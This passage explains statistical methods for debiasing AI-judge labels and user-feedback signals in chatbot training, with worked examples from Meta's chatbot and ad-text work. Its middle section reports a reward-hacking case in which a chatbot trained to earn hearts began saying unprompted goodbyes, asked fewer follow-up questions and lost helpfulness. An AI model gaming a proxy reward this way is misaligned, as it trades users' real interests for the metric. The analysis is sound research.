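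Suppose the judge picks a new model's answer over the old model's in 58% of 10,000 pairs. People label a random sample of 500 of these pairs. In that sample, the judge picks the new model 60% of the time and people pick it 54% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the new model's win rate by about 6 points, and the corrected figure is 58 + (54 − 60) = 52%.

The correction works even if the judge is inaccurate. The formula is the doubly robust estimator with the judge's labels as the predictions, and the company knows the propensities because it gave every pair a 5% chance of a human label.

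The accuracy of the result does depend on the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of the correction as

(*d* − bias²) / *m*

where *d* is the share of pairs on which judge and humans disagree and *m* is the number of human labels. With 20% disagreement, the correction's standard error is √((0.20 − 0.06²)/500), or 2.0 points. With 8% it is 1.2 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 2.2 points, so a judge that is wrong on a fifth of the pairs barely helps.

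*PPI++* (2023) adds a setting, λ, for how far to rely on the judge:

human average on audited pairs + λ · (judge's average on all pairs − judge's average on audited pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 uses the human labels alone. The best λ is roughly the covariance between the two sets of labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. With 20% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.6, and the estimate becomes 54 + 0.6 × (58 − 60) = 52.8%. The standard errors below include the small random error in the judge's overall average.

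| Judge and humans disagree on | Full correction | Best λ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of pairs | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 20% of pairs | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 40% of pairs | 2.8 points | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen λ never makes it less precise than using human labels alone. In practice, the company has to estimate λ from the same few human labels.

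Chen and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 runs, they treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the 90% intervals computed from the judge's labels alone never contained the true win rate. The tuned correction's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average.

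The method succeeded on validity but not on efficiency. Each test had only 41 to 49 human votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges appear to have added nothing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an alternative that did much worse here, with intervals 76 to 96 points wide. It estimates the judge's two error rates and solves for the true win rate, which means dividing by a number close to zero when the judge is poor.

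A result cited in *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this. Mani and colleagues showed that the tuned correction can be worse than human labels alone unless the judge's labels correlate strongly enough with people's. *ABC-Align* also cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction using that judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A company testing its strongest model may well have no judge more accurate than that model.

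### DDPO: correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to preference training. Their *debiased direct preference optimisation* (DDPO) minimises

average DPO loss with the judge's labels + average over audited pairs of *w* × (loss with the human label − loss with the judge's label)

The weight *w* is 1 if the audited answers came from the same model as the rest. An audited pair adds nothing to the second part if the human and the judge agree on it.

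Suppose people prefer detailed answers to short ones 80% of the time, but the judge prefers them only 60% of the time. Ordinary DPO on the judge's labels would learn a score gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Because the loss is linear in the label, the correction in effect raises the detailed answers' win rate from 60% to 80%, and the gap becomes log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

In the corrected loss, if the judge chose *y*₁ and the person chose *y*₂, the loss under the person's label minus the loss under the judge's equals the model's current score gap in favour of *y*₁. Unlike an ordinary DPO loss, which can't fall below zero, this difference has no lower bound, so a model flexible enough to memorise the audited pairs could keep reducing its loss without learning anything general. Xia and colleagues' proof avoids the problem by assuming bounded rewards and a model of limited flexibility.

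They prove that the trained model's shortfall in reward is at most proportional to

[√(*v*/*N*) + √(*vν*/*n*) + √*ν* · (error in the weights)] / (*βε*)

Here *N* and *n* are the numbers of AI and human labels, *v* measures the model's flexibility, *ν* is the rate of disagreement, and *ε* is a lower limit on the reference model's probabilities and on the weights. Taken literally, the bound implies that 20% disagreement would make each human label worth five. In the win-rate example, the full correction made 500 labels worth only about 630, because the variance of a yes-or-no label is at most 0.25, so *ν* should be compared with 0.25 rather than 1. The limit *ε* is also extremely small for all but very short answers, so the bound shows which errors matter but not how large the shortfall will be.

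### DIPO and the efficiency result

Xia and colleagues' other method, *debiased identity preference optimisation* (DIPO), does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Like Xu and colleagues' doubly robust training, it estimates how often people would prefer the current model's answers to the reference model's, but it uses an AI judge instead of a fitted preference model. It corrects the judge's bias using the human-labelled pairs, reweighted towards the current model's answers.

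The efficiency theorem shows that, with enough data, DIPO's estimate of the preference for the new model has a smaller squared error than one based only on human labels. If AI labels also greatly outnumber human ones, no well-behaved estimator can have a lower variance. The theorem requires the judge's error and the error in the weights both to shrink towards zero, and their product to shrink faster than 1/√*n*. If a judge always favours long answers, its error doesn't shrink to zero. With correct weights DIPO would still remove the bias, but the theorem would no longer guarantee an advantage over human labels alone.

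### What the DDPO and DIPO experiments tested

In most experiments, Xia and colleagues made the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random, then restored the correct label for a random 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels and with DPO trained on entirely correct labels. In the last row of the table, a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a larger one supplied the "human" labels, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates, measured at low sampling temperature where an experiment varied the temperature.

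| Task | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO recovered most of the loss from bad labels, but the comparison leaves out a model trained only on the correct 20% of labels, which could be a strong baseline at 40% disagreement. Random flips are also an easy kind of error to handle, because at that rate they turn an 80% preference into a 56% one without reversing it. A judge biased towards longer answers can consistently prefer the wrong answer, so the last row is the better test.

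DIPO's results were weaker than its theory suggests. On summaries at low temperature, it won 71.7% of comparisons, against 66.2% for the same method without correction. A simpler offline method, also uncorrected, won 73.1%. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO to 77.6%. This fits the arithmetic above, where the best λ is only about 0.2 at 40% disagreement. The extra term may also have helped by weakening the KL penalty relative to the preference score.

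### ABC-Align: leaving some of the bias in

However many AI labels a company collects, an unbiased correction can't remove the chance error in the human labels that the judge fails to predict. Frankel and colleagues therefore allow some bias in exchange for less noise. Their method, ABC-Align, works on the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model. It combines three gradients:

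*a* · (human labels) + *b* · (judge's labels, large batch) + (1 − *a* − *b*) · (judge's labels, audited batch)

Setting *a* = *b* = 1 applies the full correction, while *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 leaves the judge's estimate uncorrected. In general, a fraction 1 − *a* of the judge's bias remains. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the win-rate example gives 0.5 × 54 + 58 − 0.5 × 60 = 55%, halfway between the judge's figure and the fully corrected one.

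When judge labels are plentiful, the best *a* is

*B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

where *B* is the judge's bias and *S*/*n* is the part of the human labels' variance that the judge can't explain. This is the earlier trade-off between a trial and a log. For the win rate with 20% disagreement, *a* should be about 0.92 if the judge is biased by 6 points and 0.24 if it is biased by 1.

Since *B* is unknown, the method adjusts *a* and *b* during training. Bias can shorten the gradient, so the method can't just choose the values that give the shortest one. It splits each batch of human labels in half, uses the halves to estimate how much bias has changed the gradient's length, and subtracts that estimate. The proof assumes new labels at every step, but one experiment reused 50 labelled pairs over 2,000 steps, and reuse cannot show how those 50 differ from people's preferences in general.

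Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on 80,000 public comparisons. They kept human labels for 5% of the training pairs and used smaller reward models to label the rest. The unbiased method in the table, PP-SSL, fixes *a* at 1 and tunes only *b*.

| Agreement between AI and human labels | Human labels only | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 71% | 78% |
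| 66% | 66% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained scorer) | 66% | 66% | 71% |

The last row is puzzling because ABC-Align gained 5 points with a judge that agrees with people half the time, and such a judge should provide no useful information about their preferences. Some of ABC-Align's advantage may come from steadier training rather than better use of the judge.

A comparison with fixed settings supports the same conclusion. The best fixed mixture that allowed bias reached about 69% accuracy, and the best unbiased one about 67%. With automatic tuning, ABC-Align scored about 68% and PP-SSL about 64%. Most of the 4-point gap between the tuned methods therefore came from PP-SSL's poor tuning rather than its restriction to unbiased mixtures.

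ABC-Align also did best in larger tests. Frankel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using 5% human labels and AI labels, 10% of them flipped at random. The model trained with ABC-Align predicted 72% of held-out preferences, against 69% with PP-SSL and 64% with human labels alone. On school mathematics problems, where automatic answer checks replaced human labels, ABC-Align scored 72.1% with 5% of the prompts checked, and PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

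### Human labels that are not a random sample

All these corrections assume that the judge's average error is the same on the audited pairs as on the rest. Random selection ensures this, apart from chance differences. The assumption may not hold when companies send people the difficult pairs instead, which they often do because it seems a better use of people's time.

Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 pairs are difficult, and the judge overrates the new model by 30 points on those and not at all on the others. Its overall bias is 6 points, as before. If people label only difficult pairs, the measured bias is 30 points and the corrected win rate is 28% instead of 52%.

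The company can still favour difficult pairs if it gives every pair some chance of selection and records those chances. It might label 20% of the difficult pairs and 1.25% of the easy ones, which gives 400 and 100 labels. Chen and colleagues' formula uses inverse propensity weights, so each labelled difficult pair counts 5 times and each labelled easy pair 80 times. The correction is then 400 × 5 × (−30) / 10,000 = −6 points. Thumbs from users are unsuitable as an audit sample because the company doesn't know each user's chance of clicking.

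Human labels on an older model's answers cause a different error. Judges can favour long answers or answers from their own model family, as *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes, so their bias can change with the model they assess. Suppose a judge overrates detailed answers by 10 points. If 20% of the old model's answers are detailed, the old labels show an average bias of 2 points. If 80% of the new model's answers are detailed, the average bias is 8 points. The judge's figure of 58% for the new model should then be corrected to 50%, but the old labels would correct it only to 56%.

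The weight *w* in DDPO is meant for this situation. It is the same product of two probability ratios that Ackermann and colleagues used, and it has the same instability. The DDPO experiments did not test *w*, because Xia and colleagues drew their audited pairs at random from the training pairs.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested weighting across models on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5 in place of human labellers. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size looked adequate, at over 80% of the log. The weighted estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, because few of the old answers were typical of the new models. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time.

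That calibration, learned from one model's answers, also worked for three similar or better models, but it overestimated a deliberately unhelpful model's average score by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend labelling a few of each new model's answers to test whether the old calibration still holds. As with a log and a small trial, though, the calibration may pass only because the sample was too small to reveal an error. Before an important launch, a company would do better to label several hundred random pairs that include the new model's answers and compute the correction from those.

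## Meta AI's heart reactions

In a chat product, users decide which answers get a reaction, whereas a company auditing an AI judge can choose at random which answers people label. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot on users' reactions and tested the result on live users.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, and about 0.1% of its messages get one. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. A first-day heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days after joining, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who leave many hearts may like chatbots more to begin with. A 10-point difference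 is also a hundred times the average heart rate, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a few more hearts.

### A reward model for hearts

Han and colleagues trained their reward model, P[Love], on one million conversations. The latest answer had a heart in 100,000 of them and no heart in the other 900,000. They labelled these answers 1 and 0, so they counted a missing heart as a negative. The model takes up to ten turns of a conversation and predicts whether the answer will get a heart. Because the training data included far more hearts than users normally give, the model's scores are too high to be read as probabilities, but this doesn't change how it ranks answers. Given one later answer with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

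Han and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to compare answers from reactions to single answers. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on the pairs. This is encouraging, but learning from a log of hearts is harder, because the log has no genuine negative labels and its answers aren't selected at random.

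P[Love] was also known to be poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request.

### The check against ten past A/B tests

Before training on P[Love], Han and colleagues checked it against ten earlier versions of the chat model. They had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared its average score with the change in hearts it had produced in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, with a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.99, which is a strong relationship even with only ten versions. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block a release that would reduce hearts.

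Nobody had trained any of those ten versions specifically to earn hearts. They differed for other reasons, and P[Love] predicted how users would react to the differences.

### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the update used the one with the highest reward, subject to the usual KL penalty. The final A/B test randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

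| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per message, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because the helpfulness model uses Bradley–Terry scores, which have no natural zero. The differences between scores are more informative. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, and when two answers differ by that much, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 below the baseline, which lowers that rate to about 52%.

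The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also tended to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it could say goodbye and repeat it after every further message. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition in the moderate version. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

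### Why a good predictor was gamed

In the log, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so the user's decision to leave causes both the farewell and the heart. P[Love] learned to predict more hearts for farewells. The old models rarely gave unwanted farewells, so the log had few examples from which P[Love] could learn that these do badly (a gap in coverage).

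This fault would hardly have shown in the ten earlier tests. If every version says goodbye about equally often, overrating farewells raises all their average scores by the same amount, and the ranking stays right. Training, however, selects for whatever scores highest. Suppose 1% of a model's candidate answers contain a needless farewell, the reward model always ranks those first, and training keeps the best of four candidates. Then 3.9% of the kept answers contain one, and if the next round starts from that level, the share rises to about 15%. The rise in Meta's training was much smaller because the other rewards and the KL penalty limited it.

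This is another case of overoptimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats a reward model's score as a proxy for how good a chatbot is. Here there were two proxies, P[Love] for hearts and hearts for satisfaction, and one failed more than the other.

P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well after training. The average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Han and colleagues calculate 95% intervals of roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37% for the rise in hearts, so both predictions fall inside them. Farewells can't explain much of the rise. Even if every extra "bye" received hearts at double the average rate, the aggressive version's 2.1-percentage-point increase in farewells would raise hearts by only about 2%.

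The link between hearts and satisfaction was weaker. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, which users may really have liked, but the same training made the answers less helpful by the annotators' standard.

The choice of metric may have made this worse. Han and colleagues counted hearts per message. Suppose each conversation contains ten messages from the chatbot and one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart. The rate is then 0.1%. If the chatbot asks fewer questions and conversations shrink to eight messages, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, even though users leave as many hearts as before. Hearts per user would not have this problem, because random assignment fixes the number of users in each group.

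Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness model also gives the answer a high score. This should discourage the model from saying goodbye to someone who has just asked a question. It would do less to discourage good answers that leave out a follow-up question that would have kept the conversation going.

Meta was more cautious with its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried models of five user signals, including hearts. They kept only two, which predict whether the user gives a thumbs-up and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, and used them to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. They say user signals stayed noisy despite heavy filtering, and that how to use them well in reinforcement learning is still an open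 question. Predicting whether people will continue removes the incentive to say goodbye early, but it creates an incentive to keep people talking even when that doesn't help them.

### A million prompts are not a million users

The baseline received hearts on 0.1% of a million messages, or about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version received about 1,097 and the aggressive one about 1,280. Han and colleagues calculated the standard errors as if each prompt were an independent trial, and got p = 0.034 for the moderate version and p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the aggressive one.

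But the test randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. Someone who leaves one heart is probably more likely than average to leave another, and every heart from that person counts towards the same version. Each user is therefore one independent observation.

Suppose everyone who leaves a heart leaves exactly two. The baseline's 1,000 hearts then come from 500 people, and the variance of the count doubles. The p-value for the moderate version rises from 0.034 to about 0.13. In general, that result stops being significant at the 5% level once repeated use inflates the variance by a factor of more than 1.17. The usual formula for the inflation is

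1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between one user's reactions. With ten prompts each, a correlation of 0.02 is enough.

The aggressive version's result would survive inflation by a factor of almost 9, which at ten prompts per user would require a correlation of 0.89. We can therefore be fairly confident that heavy training on P[Love] increased hearts. The evidence that the moderate version's lighter training did so is much weaker, which is unfortunate because Han and colleagues recommend that version as a healthy balance. Meta could settle this by totalling hearts and messages for each user and estimating the chance error from the variation between users.

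### What silence means

Random assignment also leaves open why people reacted. If nobody leaves a heart on an answer they dislike, then for an answer *x*

P(heart | *x*) = P(satisfied | *x*) · *e*(*x*)

where the propensity *e*(*x*) is the probability that a satisfied user leaves a heart. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves this identity for any data in which some positives have labels and everything else has none. A model that counts silence as a negative learns the left side of the equation, and the two factors on the right can point in opposite directions:

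| | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who leave a heart | Answers with a heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answer | 90% | 0.05% | 0.045% |
| Friendly farewell | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

In this invented example the farewell gets almost seven times as many hearts, although fewer people are satisfied with it. Logging more data would only make the estimates in the last column more precise.

The A/B test has the same ambiguity. Suppose 70% of the baseline's answers satisfied the user. A 0.1% rate of heart reactions then implies a propensity of 0.143%. The aggressive version's rate of 0.128% could mean that satisfaction rose to 90% and the propensity stayed the same. It could equally mean that satisfaction fell to 65% and the propensity rose to 0.197%, perhaps because users are more likely to send a heart when the chatbot sends love.

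Thumbs, which ChatGPT also collects, at least include explicit negatives, but they give a distorted picture when satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates, as in the earlier example with assistants A and B. If 70% of users are satisfied and react 1% of the time, and the rest react 3% of the time, 10,000 answers bring 70 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down, so only 44% of the reactions are positive.

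If the company knew the two rates, it could correct this with inverse propensity weights. Each thumbs-up would stand for 1/0.01 = 100 answers and each thumbs-down for 1/0.03 ≈ 33, which gives 7,000 satisfied users and 3,000 dissatisfied ones.

### CausalRM: noisy reactions and uneven response rates

Two methods from March 2026, both by teams led by Hao Wang, try to make such corrections while training a reward model. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, handles feedback that contains both positives and negatives. It corrects for reactions that don't match what the user thought and applies inverse propensity weights.

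Several of the same researchers had already used this combination to recommend films and products. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, write ρ₀₁ for the share of true positives recorded as negative and ρ₁₀ for the share of true negatives recorded as positive. If the true share of satisfied people is *p*, the recorded share is

(1 − ρ₀₁) · *p* + ρ₁₀ · (1 − *p*)

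Suppose that, among people who react, 5% of the satisfied press thumbs-down by mistake and 20% of the dissatisfied press thumbs-up to be polite. If 70% are satisfied, the recorded thumbs-up share is 0.95 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 72.5%. Solving for the satisfied share *p* gives (0.725 − 0.2) / 0.75 = 70%.

To train a model, Li and colleagues build the same correction into the loss. Let ℓ₁ be the loss if the user was satisfied and ℓ₀ the loss if not. A recorded positive then contributes

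[(1 − ρ₁₀) · ℓ₁ − ρ₀₁ · ℓ₀] / (1 − ρ₀₁ − ρ₁₀)

and a recorded negative contributes the same expression with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged. Averaged over the recording errors, this equals the loss on the true reactions.

To estimate the error rates, Li and colleagues assume that the data contain at least one case that is certain to be a true positive and one that is certain to be a true negative. The highest recorded rate in the data is then 1 − ρ₀₁, and the lowest is ρ₁₀. They consider this assumption easy to satisfy among thousands of ratings, since one fully reliable reviewer is enough. That seems optimistic, because the assumption concerns the probability of satisfaction given all the information the model has about a case, and one sincere rating doesn't make that probability 100%. If even the worst answers in the example please 10% of people, the lowest recorded rate is 27.5% rather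 than 20%, and the corrected satisfaction rate is 67% instead of 70%.

A more serious limit is that the weighting can't correct for annoyed people reacting more than contented ones to the same answer. Li and colleagues' propensity depends only on recorded features, and *CausalRM*'s is the probability of feedback on a given response. In the thumbs example, users react to 1.6% of answers overall. An analyst who knows only this will multiply every reaction by 1/0.016 = 62.5. The 70 thumbs-up become 4,375 and the 90 thumbs-down become 5,625, so the positive share is still 44%. Weights based on these propensities can still correct for some kinds of answer attracting more reactions than others.

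*CausalRM* reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two benchmarks that test whether a model handles harmful requests safely. These gains show that the reward model was useful for safety training, but showing that it had recovered what users thought would take an independent measure of satisfaction.

### ImplicitRM: when there are no negatives

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat the harder case, where the log contains only positive actions, such as copying an answer, and silence. Their method, ImplicitRM, assigns each answer to one of four groups:

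| | User inclined to act | User not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copies the answer | Silent |
| Dissatisfied | Silent | Silent |

One small network estimates the probability *s* that the user is satisfied, and another estimates the probability *t* that the user is inclined to act. For a silent answer, the probability that the user was nevertheless satisfied is

*s*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *st*)

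With *s* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.1, this is 0.63/0.93, or 68%. Training therefore counts the silent answer as 68% of a positive and 32% of a negative, instead of a whole negative. The method then updates both networks, recalculates the groups, and repeats. When reactions are as rare as hearts, a silent answer barely changes the estimate of satisfaction. If *t* were 0.001, the estimate would fall from 70% to 69.98%.

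Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated answers. They split the ratings at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied, hid some of the positives, and measured how much of the variation in the true labels the reward model explained (R²).

| Dataset | Silence as negative | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
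| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

They also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse harmful requests. Replacing the naive reward model with ImplicitRM reduced unsafe answers from 16.2% to 7.4% on HarmBench and from 23.5% to 11.7% on WildGuardMix.

Counting silence as a negative clearly did badly, and several methods improved on it. ImplicitRM's contribution is harder to judge. In one check, Wang and colleagues removed the satisfied-but-silent group, so that every silent answer counted fully as a negative. This gives the satisfaction network exactly the naive loss, yet R² on UltraFeedback was 0.45, compared with 0.15 for the naive method. Tuning or some other difference in training probably explains this gap and could explain part of the full method's advantage too.

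The simulation also left out most of the difficulties in Meta's log. Wang and colleagues hid positives at random, so a satisfied user was equally likely to react to a fact, a poem or a farewell. The lowest reaction rate they tested among satisfied users was 10%. If 70% of Meta's users were satisfied, about 0.14% of those satisfied users left a heart.

### Two factors and one number

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But those probabilities come from *s* and *t*, which the method has to estimate, and the log shows only their product.

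Suppose users copy 7% of a certain kind of answer. ImplicitRM could start with *s* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.1. It then counts all the copied answers and 68% of the silent ones as positives, so its new estimate of satisfaction is 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.68 ≈ 0.70, the same as before. If it starts with *s* = 0.35 and *t* = 0.2, the estimate stays at 0.35. If it starts with *s* = 0.07 and *t* = 1, which is the naive method, the estimate stays at 0.07. All three pairs fit the log perfectly, and the update doesn't favour any of them. The formulas also treat *s* and *t* symmetrically, so swapping the two networks would fit the log equally well. In practice, the estimate depends on where the networks start and how they generalise across texts.

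Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the problem ill-defined for this reason. They describe two further assumptions that together make it solvable: the propensity depends on only some of the recorded features, and at every value of those features some cases are certain to be positive.

For a chatbot, the propensity might depend only on the topic, and each topic might have some kind of answer that satisfies everyone. The highest rate of hearts within a topic would then equal its propensity. If the best coding answers get hearts 0.1% of the time and the best companionship answers 0.5%, then a coding answer with a rate of 0.07% satisfies 70% of users, and a companionship answer with a rate of 0.25% satisfies 50%. The first assumption fails if tone also affects the propensity, as it seems to have done at Meta, and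 the analyst would then mistake the warmest answers for the most satisfying ones.

Another approach is to assume a shape for the two functions. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that the log identifies both functions if each is a logistic curve with its own parameters. The result depends on the functions having exactly this shape, and large neural networks are popular because they don't impose one.

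*PUe* (2026) shows that errors in a propensity near zero can cause a large bias, so small mistakes matter more when reactions are rare. If the true propensity is 0.1% and the analyst estimates 0.05%, each heart gets a weight of 2,000 instead of 1,000. One cautious response is sensitivity analysis, which *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes for propensities that may be wrong by up to a chosen amount. If an answer gets hearts 0.07% of the time and the propensity is between 0.08% and 0.14%, satisfaction is between 50% and 87.5%. The company can't tell from the log whether that range was wide enough.

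### Asking randomly chosen users

The missing information is cheap to collect by experiment. The company can pick answers at random and ask the users who received them whether they were satisfied. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) uses a small random sample of this kind to estimate propensities that depend on the rating itself:

P(react | rating) = P(rating | react) · P(react) / P(rating)

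The log supplies every term on the right-hand side of the equation except P(rating), which comes from the sample. In the thumbs example, users react to 1.6% of answers, and 43.75% of the reactions are positive. If 70% of users in the sample are satisfied, the propensity to react is 0.4375 × 1.6% / 0.7 = 1% for satisfied users and 0.5625 × 1.6% / 0.3 = 3% for dissatisfied ones. These are the true rates, and they replace the prior guess about click rates that Morandi and Viswanathan's correction needed.

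If the propensity also varies between kinds of answer, the company would need more than a single overall figure. It would want ratings of each kind, such as farewells, factual answers and refusals. In the earlier example, 500 ratings each of factual answers and farewells would give satisfaction rates of 90% and 60%, with standard errors of about 1 and 2 points. That is easily precise enough to reverse the ranking by hearts. For finer distinctions, the company could train a model on the whole log to predict satisfaction, then use the random ratings to correct its predictions, as it would correct an AI judge.

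The sample must cover answers from throughout the conversation, since hearts already over-represent endings. Enough people must also reply, because non-response reintroduces selection bias. Suppose 70% of those who reply are satisfied. If 90% reply, the true rate for everyone asked is between 63% and 73%, whatever the others think. If 40% reply, it is between 28% and 88%, which is still narrower than the range of 0.7% to 99.1% from the thumbs log alone.

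Meta could have added such a question to its A/B test. With 2,000 replies for each version, the difference in satisfaction between two versions would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. If everyone replied, Meta would have had to ask about 6,000 of the roughly three million answers, or one in 500. That would probably have been enough to tell whether satisfaction rose to 90% or fell to 65% alongside the extra hearts.

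## Facebook ad texts: comparisons that hold everything else fixed

A click on an ad is easier to interpret than a heart on a chatbot's answer, because Facebook records every time it shows an ad (an *impression*) as well as every click. The log therefore includes the times people saw an ad and didn't click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used such a log to train AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' texts, and then tested the model in a randomised trial.

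AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a tool for advertisers. An advertiser writes a text, AdLlama suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five texts to run in the same ad. The aim was to suggest texts with a higher *click-through rate*, which is clicks divided by impressions. But that rate also depends on the image, the audience and the advertiser.

### Comparing texts within one ad

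Suppose restaurants and estate agents each wrote half of the texts in the log, and restaurants get more clicks because their photographs are more appealing. Exclamation marks appear in 80% of the restaurants' texts and 20% of the estate agents'.

| Click-through rate | With exclamation mark | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Estate agents | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| **Average in the log** | 3.1% | 1.6% |

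Exclamation marks reduce clicks by a tenth in both trades, yet texts that contain them have almost twice the average click-through rate. An analyst could adjust for the trade, but not for how appealing each photograph is.

Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing texts only within the same ad. Advertisers had long been able to enter several of their own texts for one ad through a feature called Multiple Text Optimization, with the same image, title and targeting settings for each text. In each pair of texts, the one with the higher click-through rate became the preferred answer and the other the rejected one. In the example, the text without the exclamation mark would be preferred in both trades.

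The reason is a subtraction. Let *a* be the contribution of everything that an ad's texts share, and *q* the contribution of the text itself, both on a logarithmic scale. The difference between two texts is then

(*a* + *q*₁) − (*a* + *q*₀) = *q*₁ − *q*₀

The analyst doesn't need to know what *a* contains. This makes the log a *natural experiment*, in which ordinary events vary one factor and leave the others unchanged. However, any differences between the texts remain in the comparison, because the subtraction removes only what they share.

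Jiang and colleagues also tried a *pointwise* reward model, trained on single texts labelled with their click-through rates. It was worse at ordering similar texts, though they don't report by how much. A pointwise model has to fit differences between advertisers, such as restaurants getting more clicks than estate agents, and these don't help it choose between two texts for the same restaurant.

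### From seven million pairs to AdLlama

The training set contained about 7 million pairs. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model, which picked the winner in about 57% of held-out pairs.

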